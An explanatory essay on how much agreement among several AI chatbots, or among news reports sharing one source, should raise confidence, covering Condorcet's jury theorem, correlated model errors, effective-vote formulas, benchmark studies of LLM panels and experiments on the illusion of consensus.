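# Does visible agreement among several AI systems inflate human trust beyond its evidential worth?

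## When agreement is evidence

People who ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems questions often cannot check the answers, but they can ask several systems and see whether the answers match. Some software does this automatically and takes a vote among the models. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the systems make their mistakes independently, which users cannot tell from the matching answers alone. Three systems that err independently will seldom give the same wrong answer, so their agreement can be excellent evidence, but when systems make the same mistakes, the second and third answers add little to the first.

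Mathematicians have studied how strong agreement is as evidence since the eighteenth century, and psychologists have studied how people respond to it since at least the 1950s. Both lines of work apply when a user asks three chatbots whether two medicines interact and all three say "no". How much more confident should the user be than after the first answer alone?

An adviser is any person or AI system whose answer a decision-maker sees before deciding, and several advisers who answer the same question form a panel. The evidential worth of their agreement is how much it should raise the probability that the answer is right. This is hard to judge mainly because it depends on how the advisers came to agree.

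### Advisers who err separately

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group voting on a yes/no question. If the members are equally accurate, err independently, and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. In a very large group, it is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make it more likely that most come up right. With three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time, and with five about 84%.

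Those percentages describe a panel before anyone has answered. The user with three matching answers has already seen the votes and wants to know whether this particular answer is right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives that probability from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a unanimous panel the derivation is short. Let K be the number of advisers, p the accuracy of each, and q = 1 − p the chance that each one errs. Suppose that before anyone answered, "yes" and "no" were equally likely. If the panel's answer is right, then all K advisers were right together, which has probability p^K. If it is wrong, all K erred together, which has probability q^K. The probability that a unanimous answer is right is therefore

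p^K / (p^K + q^K) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^K).

If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.7%. They agree on 37% of questions, and they are right in about 93% of those cases. When five such advisers agree, they are right about 99% of the time. On these assumptions, the user who gave the first chatbot's answer a 70% chance of being right should raise that to about 93% once the second and third chatbots agree.

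The same reasoning applies to split panels. If h advisers say one thing and k say the other, each dissenting vote cancels one majority vote, and the exponent K becomes the margin h − k. A 2–1 split leaves the user at 70%, as a single adviser would, and a 4–1 split is worth as much as a 3–0 vote. List gives an odd-looking example in which a jury that splits 507 to 493 provides better evidence than a jury of twelve that votes 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

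Readers have good reason to doubt that result, because it assumes that p is known for certain. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson instead assume that every level of accuracy is equally likely, then use the vote to revise that estimate. The worth of the majority then depends on the size of the jury as well as on the margin, because a thousand people who divide almost evenly look a good deal like a thousand people guessing.

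List's general formula also includes the probability that the answer was right before anyone voted. If the user had begun with good grounds to give "no" only a one-in-ten chance, agreement among three independent chatbots would raise that chance to about 59%, not 93%.

### What independence requires

All these calculations depend on conditional independence, which means that once the right answer is fixed, one adviser's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. The right answer has to be fixed because good advisers are not independent in the ordinary sense. They are all trying to report the same fact, so one "yes" makes the next "yes" more likely. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, writes the condition for a true claim A as P(Aj | Ai and A) = P(Aj | A), where Ai and Aj stand for two procedures each producing that claim. If A is true, knowing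 that the first procedure produced it does not help predict whether the second will.

Advisers who have never met may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes can correlate votes even when no voter influences another. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and scientists in one field learn the same methods. If one of them errs, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to have erred too.

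Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and watches ten jurors in a row vote "not guilty". The observer would expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too, because ten errors strongly suggest that something in the courtroom evidence is misleading. Under Condorcet's assumption, however, the ten votes would not help predict the eleventh. Dietrich and List build a model that allows for misleading evidence. In it, however many jurors there are and however well they read the evidence, the jury's reliability cannot exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of five, the ceiling is 80%, even for a unanimous jury.

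Chatbots have common causes of their own. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) mention shared training data and shared lineage, meaning that one model may descend from another. They also discuss a user who asks the same model the same question several times. If the model and prompt stay the same, the answers are independent for that question, and each has the same chance of being right. But if that chance is below one half, further answers make the majority more likely to be wrong.

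In the extreme case, a model is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the other 30%. If asked the same question ten times, it gives the same answer each time, and that answer is 70% likely to be right, no more than if the model had been asked once. The draws are independent once the question is fixed, but perfectly correlated across questions. A user who does not know which kind of question they have asked has to go by the correlation across questions.

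The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general tension in jury theorems. Independence is believable only if one holds fixed everything the voters have in common. But in some of the situations this describes, such as a trial with a convincing liar in the witness box, most voters get it wrong, and then the assumption that each voter is more often right than wrong fails. Hudson objects more strongly that conditional independence cannot explain why scientists value agreement between very different methods, since a trivially altered repeat of an experiment can also satisfy it. This is a fair objection to treating the condition as a guarantee of good evidence, but it is less damaging to the arithmetic, which still holds as long as one accounts for the common causes.

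### When more agreement means less

To add the simplest kind of common cause to the running example, suppose that the chatbots answer independently on half of all questions and all give one shared answer on the other half. That shared answer is right 70% of the time, so each chatbot is as accurate as before. The user cannot tell which half a given question belongs to.

With three advisers, the panel is unanimous and right on 52.15% of questions. The half with a shared answer contributes 35 percentage points (0.5 × 0.7), and the independent half contributes 17.15 (0.5 × 0.343). The panel is unanimous and wrong on 16.35% of questions (15% plus 1.35%). A unanimous answer is therefore right about 76% of the time (52.15/68.5). With five advisers, the figure is 74%.

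| Advisers, all agreeing | Worth if always independent | Worth if they share one answer half the time | Chance that the agreement came from a shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | – |
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 73% |
| 5 | 99% | 74% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 71% | 97% |

The last column explains the fall. Independent advisers who are right only 70% of the time rarely all agree once there are many of them, whereas advisers who repeat one answer always do. So the more advisers agree without a dissenter, the more likely it is that the user is seeing one answer repeated. If four of the five chatbots say "no" and one says "yes", they cannot all have been repeating a shared answer, so the ordinary formula applies with a margin of three. The majority answer is then 93% likely to be correct, compared with 74% when all five agree.

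Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out several cases with this structure. The simplest is a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay has an error rate of 30%, so the laboratory repeats it. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during production, and those test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British rises to about 95% after five positive results in a row, then falls back towards 50% as more come in, because contamination better explains an unbroken string of positives from such a poor test.

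Gunn and colleagues' second case is the police line-up. They took error rates from experiments with staged crimes, in which witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time and would pick a given innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that nine witnesses in ten choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three. They connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges voted to condemn.

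Sasahara and colleagues call this effect the "paradox of unanimity". Its strength depends on quantities that somebody has to guess. Gunn and colleagues assumed the rate and size of the bias, and they say the exact shape of their curve for the Sanhedrin is unlikely to be correct, not least because judges talk to one another. In the chatbot example, if the advisers share an answer on one question in ten instead of one in two, a unanimous answer from three advisers is about 87% likely to be right, and adding two more who agree leaves that figure about the same. The examples also differ in how far confidence can fall. A contaminated test carries no information about where the pot was made, so confidence falls back to the starting odds. A shared answer from a 70% accurate source is still as informative as one adviser, so confidence never drops below 70%.

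Milder forms of dependence also weaken agreement as evidence. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of fourteen advisers, each 70% accurate, whose errors were partly correlated. When the hidden scores that determined who erred had a correlation of 0.2, all fourteen advisers were wrong on about one question in 2,000, compared with about one in twenty million for independent advisers.

Dependence does not necessarily make agreement weaker evidence. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that consensus is more reliable among more autonomous experts, but Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found a weak step in it. Dependent experts agree more often, and the proof assumes that they do so only on false claims, when the extra agreement could be on true claims, false claims or both.

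A made-up panel shows that Wright is correct. Suppose all three advisers are right on 55% of questions and exactly one is right on the other 45%. Each is 70% accurate and their errors are positively correlated, yet when all three agree they are never wrong. Experts who check one another's reasoning might behave somewhat like this, and Wright describes two who can jointly rule out alternatives that neither could exclude alone. In the shared-answer example, sharing instead weakens unanimity as evidence, because it makes unanimous right answers about one and a half times as common as independence would, and unanimous wrong answers about six times as common. A user therefore needs to know how often a panel is unanimously wrong compared with how often it is unanimously right.

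### The effective number of votes

Few people have that information for the systems they use. A rougher summary is the effective number of votes, the number of independent advisers that would carry as much information as the actual, correlated panel. The idea goes back some way: Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies a formula from survey statistics to panels of language models:

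effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Here k is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation between their errors. To get r, one marks each adviser's answers as right or wrong, computes the correlation for every pair of advisers, and takes the mean. The k advisers count as k votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. For values in between, they count as fewer than 1/r votes, however many advisers are added. This is because an average over correlated answers is noisier than an average over the same number of independent ones, so fewer independent answers can match it. Kohli's panel of nine models came to about two effective votes.

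In the running example, r is 0.5, so three chatbots are worth 1.5 votes, five are worth about 1.7, and a thousand are worth just under two.

The formula assumes that all pairs of advisers are about equally correlated. Kohli tested this assumption with a second method and found it adequate for that panel. The formula also describes a panel's performance over many questions, not the worth of one unanimous verdict. Going from three chatbots to five raises the effective votes from 1.5 to 1.7, but the worth of a unanimous answer falls from 76% to 74%. Using the effective votes in place of K in the unanimity formula would give about 78% and 80%, which are both too high and show an increase instead of a decrease.

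The average correlation also doesn't determine how accurate a panel's majority is. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers, each 70% accurate, with a correlation of about 0.52. All three are right on 50% of the questions, two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. The majority is therefore right 80% of the time, slightly more often than with three independent advisers. The shared-answer panel has nearly the same correlation, but its majority is right only 74% of the time. A low effective number of votes is thus a good warning that agreement may be worth less than it seems, but it can't reliably show exactly how much less.

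### Trust inflation

Suppose that seeing three chatbots agree raises the user's confidence from 70% to 90%. Trust inflation is the user's stated confidence minus the confidence that the evidence warrants. If the chatbots are independent, the warranted figure is 93% and the user is slightly too cautious. If they share an answer half the time, it is 76% and the user's trust is inflated by 14 percentage points.

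Higher confidence in a unanimous panel than in a single adviser is therefore not enough to show that trust is inflated. Some increase is nearly always warranted, and a user whose confidence stayed at 70% after three independent advisers agreed would be ignoring good evidence. Sasahara and colleagues similarly say that over-trust arises when people rely on unanimity more than the evidence warrants, for instance because they treat advisers with correlated errors as independent.

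An experimenter needs a benchmark to show that agreement inflates trust. One way is to control how the advisers err, compute the warranted probability, and ask participants for their own estimate on the same scale. A trust rating from one to seven wouldn't work here because it has no warranted value to compare it with. Another way is to show two groups the same agreement, with the advisers drawing on separate sources for one group and a single shared source for the other, and see whether the groups' confidence differs. If it doesn't, at least one group must be miscalibrated, but the experimenter can't tell which from the comparison alone. Participants who say 84% in both versions of the chatbot example are nine points too low in one and eight points too high in the other.

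### Why people go along with a consensus

The consensus heuristic is the rule of thumb that what many agree on is probably right. It is sound under Condorcet's conditions, but a person can apply it by counting how many agree, without asking how they came to agree.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for following a group. Under informational influence, people accept what another person says "as evidence about reality", while under normative influence they conform to what others expect. This matters for measuring trust because someone who wants to fit in may give the group's answer without believing it.

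In a classic experiment from the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a given line, after six to eight others, all secretly working for him, had announced the same wrong answer. His 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials, according to Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023). The figure has held up fairly well. The average across 44 close replications was 25%, and Franzen and Mader found 33% in their own replication, or 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

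Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative from informational influence by changing Asch's set-up. Participants who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the group, compared with 5.9 for those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. The average rose to 12.5 when another set of participants, also behind partitions, heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, and about half of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Normative influence was clearly strong. The errors made behind partitions without the prize look more like informational influence, but not purely so, since many participants had not understood that their answers were anonymous. The samples were also small, with 13 to 15 people in each of these conditions.

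A user alone with three chat windows has no one around to disapprove, so informational influence is the more obvious way that agreement among chatbots would raise trust. Whether people also feel pressure to fit in with software is an empirical question.

Single-source consensus is agreement among reports that all rest on one original source, as when five newspaper articles repeat a claim from the same study. Psychologists also call this "false consensus", but it differs from the false consensus effect, which Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named in 1977. That effect is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their own views and choices. In one of their experiments, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought most other students would make the same choice they did. The students misjudged how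 many people shared their view, whereas a reader misled by single-source consensus may count the articles correctly but misjudge how much separate evidence lies behind them.

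## A panel of nine language models worth about two votes

Researchers can measure how often a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong by giving it many questions with known answers. Kohli did this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

The main task was language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. People disagree about cases such as whether a man playing a guitar on a stage is performing for an audience, so Kohli used three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and counted the most common label as the right answer. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally between those on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot.

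### How Kohli counted the votes

For each model, Kohli recorded whether it departed from the human majority on each of 1,000 items, counting every departure as an error. On the main dataset, the models each erred on 28% to 36% of items, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.39 across the 36 pairs. Two typical models were therefore both wrong on roughly 19% of items, compared with about 11% if their errors had been independent. By the effective-votes formula, nine models with that correlation are worth 2.18 votes, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise the total past 2.6. On the other two datasets, the nine models were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes.

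To find out how much the overlap in errors hurt the panel, Kohli simulated one whose members had the same error rates but erred independently. Kohli divided the items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, then tabulated how often each model gave each label at each level, for each correct label. The simulation drew each model's vote at random from its own table, independently of the others, and took the majority.

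After 10,000 rounds per item, the simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, while the real majority was right on 72.0% of items. The best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, and on the other two datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy raised the panel's score only to 72.2%. But a user without an answer key couldn't have known which model was best. The average panel member was right on about 68% of items, so a user would have done slightly better, on average, by taking the vote than by picking a model at random.

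### What nine matching answers were worth

All nine models gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that label was right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one model gave a different label, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. So a user who saw nine matching answers would have good reason to be more confident than a user who saw one answer.

But nine independent models would have justified far more confidence. Kohli puts the accuracy of their unanimous answers at 99.99%. A user who expected that accuracy from the actual panel would overtrust its unanimous answers by nine percentage points, because one in eleven is wrong rather than one in 10,000.

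Unanimity was also much more common than it would be among independent models. Nine independent models of average accuracy would all be right on about 3% of items and all wrong on about one item in 25,000. In Kohli's panel, all nine were right on 29% of items and all wrong on 5.1% (51 items), and they chose the same wrong label on 29 of those 51. Correlation made joint success about ten times as common and joint failure more than a thousand times as common. This calculation ignores differences in difficulty between items, but in Kohli's simulation, which allows for them, all nine still failed on fewer than one item in 1,000.

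Suppose two independent models are each as accurate as an average member of the panel, and each model's errors are split equally between the two wrong labels. When these two models agree, they are right about 90% of the time. Nine matching answers from the real panel were worth about the same. The close match with the panel's 2.18 effective votes is partly luck, because that figure doesn't measure the worth of a unanimous verdict.

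### Ambiguous items and older models

One could object that the models' "errors" were merely minority views. An error here means a departure from the human majority, which may not be right on contested items. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label won half of the human votes. On average, 35% of people chose the panel's supposedly wrong answer.

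But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 votes. They counted as 1.99 votes on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which a model picks the better of two responses.

Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and treated them as a panel. On the main dataset, those ten labels were worth 5.8 votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. The people labeled the same ambiguous sentences as the models and were scored against the same majority, but their errors overlapped much less. Drawing new labels for each item removes any habits that particular people share across items, so a fixed panel of ten people might be somewhat more correlated.

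Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

The age of the models is a more serious objection. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have since superseded most of those on the panel. If better models made more varied mistakes, Kohli's figures would understate the value of a current panel.

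### More accurate models share more errors

The largest comparison suggests the opposite. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

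Kim and colleagues used regression to find out which pairs matched most. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. Some of this may be because strong models rarely miss easy questions, so the questions that two of them both miss more often have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Either way, upgrading every chatbot on a panel makes each answer more reliable but makes the remaining errors more alike.

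Tests in 2026 found substantial overlap among newer models too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen had predicted 2.3% from the correlations between every pair of models. The prediction was probably too low because some problems defeat every model at once, which correlations between pairs can't fully capture. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and the shared failures don't necessarily show agreement, because models can fail with different wrong answers.

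Language models often choose the same wrong answer in multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because it may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. In that case, random guessing among the three wrong options would produce a figure well above a third.

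A majority vote of the fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus is not a route to reliability. That holds for majority votes, but unanimous answers were more reliable. All fifteen models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so when all fifteen agreed, they were right at least 95% of the time.

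In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested the most recent pool of models, 38 in total, including GPT-5.6. They wanted to predict, without an answer key, which models would share errors. Their method joins two models' responses to the same open-ended prompt and compresses the result. The more structure the two texts share, the smaller the compressed file. After adjusting for the length of the responses and the characters in them, they compared this measure with the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks.

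Models with less similar text shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, but the relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Five-model panels chosen for dissimilar text gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels whose models were equally accurate. Tieman and Markou think this gain is small partly because the models, which came from 20 providers, vary so little.

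### Where agreement is good evidence

The strongest case for trusting agreement comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved each problem separately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, all four agreed on about 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On 60 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), they were right every time they all agreed.

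Yet pairs of these models from different families had an error correlation of 0.47, which would make four models worth about 1.7 effective votes. Agreement was still excellent evidence in mathematics. The answer can be almost any number or expression, so models that fail on the same problem tend to give different wrong answers, and the user sees them disagree.

Liu turns this into a formula. The chance that a panel agrees on a wrong answer is the chance that all its members err, multiplied by the chance that they then all give the same wrong answer. Suppose four models all fail together on 5% of problems, and each then has a 50% chance of giving the most common wrong answer. All four give that answer on only 0.3% of problems (0.05 × 0.5⁴). A yes/no question, such as whether two medicines interact, has only one wrong answer, so all four give it on the full 5% of problems.

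Liu's results were much weaker on multiple-choice tests. When the four models agreed, they were right on 76.9% of questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 70.2% in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question. The GPQA figure is based on only about 26 unanimous answers. The majority answer from Liu's panel was right on 45.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, whereas Chen measured 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample of the same test. Differences in prompting or marking might explain this gap. Until it is explained, the two multiple-choice figures are weak evidence about how often current models share a misconception.

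| Panel and test | Majority answer right | Unanimous answer right | Number of unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 models, language inference | 72.0% | 90.9% | 319 |
| Manrique and colleagues: 15 models, Colombian law | 84.3% | at least 95% | 95–100 |
| Liu: 4 models, MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | about 425 |
| Liu: 4 models, GPQA | 36.9% | 76.9% | about 26 |
| Liu: 4 models, MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 70.2% | about 480 |

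In every row, a unanimous answer was more reliable than a majority answer. But the reliability of unanimous answers ranged from 70% to over 99%, and a user who sees matching answers cannot tell which row applies.

Agreement among repeated answers from one model is a poorer guide to whether the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course who asked each question 50 times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. When the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer to a GPQA question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. The full model repeated its answers more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate.

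Ding also ran a small check on models from different companies, using 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on ten. Their general preferences among the options would have produced a match 38% of the time. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on six of the twelve questions both got wrong, which could be chance.

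### Why different models make the same mistakes

Shared lineage is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can compare pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. The difference is usually small. In Kohli's panel, the two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for the rest. The three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Liu found 0.52 within a family and 0.47 between families. In the Colombian study, the strongest models resembled one another more than they resembled weaker models from the same company.

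Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much a user gains by mixing families. They considered two models judging whether claims are true, and asked how often both accept a false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

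The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent models would have, and the rest comes from correlation. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their correlation is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that overlap to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. So choosing a more accurate second model can reduce shared errors more than choosing one from a different family.

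Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues fit this. They tested fifteen open-weight models, mostly using simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but how often both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

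They also examined the models' direct yes/no verdicts. After they corrected for a tendency to say "yes", between 8% and 37% of what both models in a typical pair accepted was false on three of the datasets, and under 3% on a fourth dataset of simple factual statements. The models were as small as 1.7 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first, so these figures probably overstate the danger for someone using leading chatbots.

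The questions are another source of shared errors. Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten hardest questions for their models. Two referred to a document the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. On two others the right answer was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more concrete option. The order of the options can also matter. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%, and the models tended not to pick option D, whatever it contained. This kind of bias could make models agree even when they share no false belief.

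Models also fail together when there are no answer options, so tempting wrong options can't fully explain their shared errors. Chen asked the GPQA questions again without the options, and all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of about 0.6, and model family had no clear effect.

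Sometimes the models are right and the answer key is wrong, so these studies undervalue their agreement. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models that work with both images and text unanimously contradicted the key on 8.9% of questions. Such cases are worth rechecking, but they don't prove the key wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three disputed questions, which found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one. In the study of estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

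That leaves shared training data and distillation, which is training on other models' outputs. Both are plausible, because companies train their models on much the same public text, and a model that learns from another's answers may also learn its mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests shared data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture to explain why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made highly correlated errors on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But forecasts would have correlated errors even without any of these. If two forecasters both give an event a 70% chance, their errors are identical whether or not it happens, even if both reasoned well.

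Tieman and Markou likewise present convergence in data, architecture and distillation as an intuition rather than a finding. The family comparisons don't settle the question either, because models from rival companies may have trained on the same text or on each other's answers. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. To separate the effects of shared data and distillation, researchers would have to train models with known amounts of each, which none of these studies did.

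## News reports that agree because they share one source

Shared errors among language models inflate trust only if people fail to allow for them. News readers can notice a shared source more easily than chatbot users can, because an article usually names the expert or study it relies on. Someone who reads four articles quoting the same economist can see that all four report one person's opinion. If readers miss the overlap even then, chatbot users are unlikely to notice it.

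### Four articles quoting one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, recruited 240 American adults online and gave them invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Four articles said it would and one said it would not. Each relied on one expert, whose name appeared in blue underlined text, like a link.

A third of the participants read five articles about the economy, four of them positive, and each article cited a different expert. Another third read the same articles, except that the four positive ones all cited the same expert. The rest read only one positive and one negative article. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

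People who read the single-source articles were 13 points more confident than people who read one article on each side, even though both groups heard from one expert on each side. They were only 2 points less confident than people who heard from five experts. Participants who counted articles rather than experts would have given ratings close to these.

Participants had noticed the repeated name. Most could pick out the experts from a list of ten, and the pattern was the same among those who picked every name correctly.

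Yousif and colleagues ran further experiments, each with 240 new people, to rule out other explanations. The second experiment used student essays about a Swedish tax proposal, because readers might assume that journalists check their experts. Every positive essay contained the same six facts, so people who read four essays learned no more than people who read one. In the third experiment, participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating.

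Participants in the fourth first said whether they would find articles more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the same source and a third saw no difference. The table includes only the half who chose separate sources. Each figure is how many points higher confidence was than among people who read one article on each side.

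| Experiment | Separate sources | One source repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Japan's economy, news articles | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 2. Swedish tax, student essays | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 3. Japan's economy, sources recalled first | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 4. Japan's economy, people who had preferred separate sources | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 5. A bear at a school, news articles | 23 | 4 | 19 |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant. The fourth result is the most striking, because people seemed to ignore a principle they had just endorsed, but it is also the least certain. Judging from the reported statistics, only about 35 of these people read the articles with separate sources and about 44 read the single-source ones. With groups this small, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so they may have acted on their stated belief to some extent.

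The third experiment also gave slight evidence that people partly discount articles that share a source. When Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifth of ratings from each group, the single-source articles were significantly less convincing than the independent ones. A replication gave the same result.

In the fifth experiment, the articles reported whether students had seen a bear on a school campus. This time people discounted the repeated source almost completely. They were 19 points less confident when all the positive articles quoted the same student than when each quoted a different student. The researchers concluded that people do more than count articles, and that the illusion is strongest for questions whose answers are hard to know.

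The 13-point rise in the first experiment is all trust inflation if three more articles quoting the same expert add no evidence. But the participants who heard from five experts may have been too cautious. If the experts erred independently and were each right 70% of the time, a four-to-one split would justify 93% confidence and a one-to-one split 50%, a difference of 43 points. Participants' ratings differed by 15 points.

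The comparison is loose, because the scale measured agreement rather than probability and economic forecasters may be less accurate than that. Still, *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019), a review of research on how people use majority opinion, describes an experiment that points the same way. Participants estimated the chance that an assembly's majority had chosen the better of two options, and their estimates were consistently too low. So readers may treat the two kinds of agreement alike partly because they undervalue independent agreement.

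### Experiments in which people noticed the overlap

Other experiments from the same year seemed to contradict the illusion. Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton gave participants short stories in which three friends all thought poorly of a restaurant. In one version the friends just gave their opinions, and in the other each added that the same person had told them it was disappointing. Participants gave the friends' agreement less weight in the second version. According to Mercier and Morin, people also discounted agreement among informants who had all witnessed the same event, or who all had a motive to praise a restaurant because a friend owned it.

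*Social influence and informational independence* (Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, 2020) points out a flaw in the restaurant story. Friends who call a restaurant disappointing have presumably eaten there, but friends who quote Peter may not have. Participants could therefore have been discounting hearsay, whether it came from one person or three. The bear experiment avoids this problem because every article in both versions relied on a student's report of what was on campus.

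Older persuasion experiments, which Mercier and Morin also review, found that people respond to whether sources seem separate. David Wilder showed in 1977 that four people were least persuasive when he described them as one group of four, more persuasive as two groups of two, and most persuasive as four individuals.

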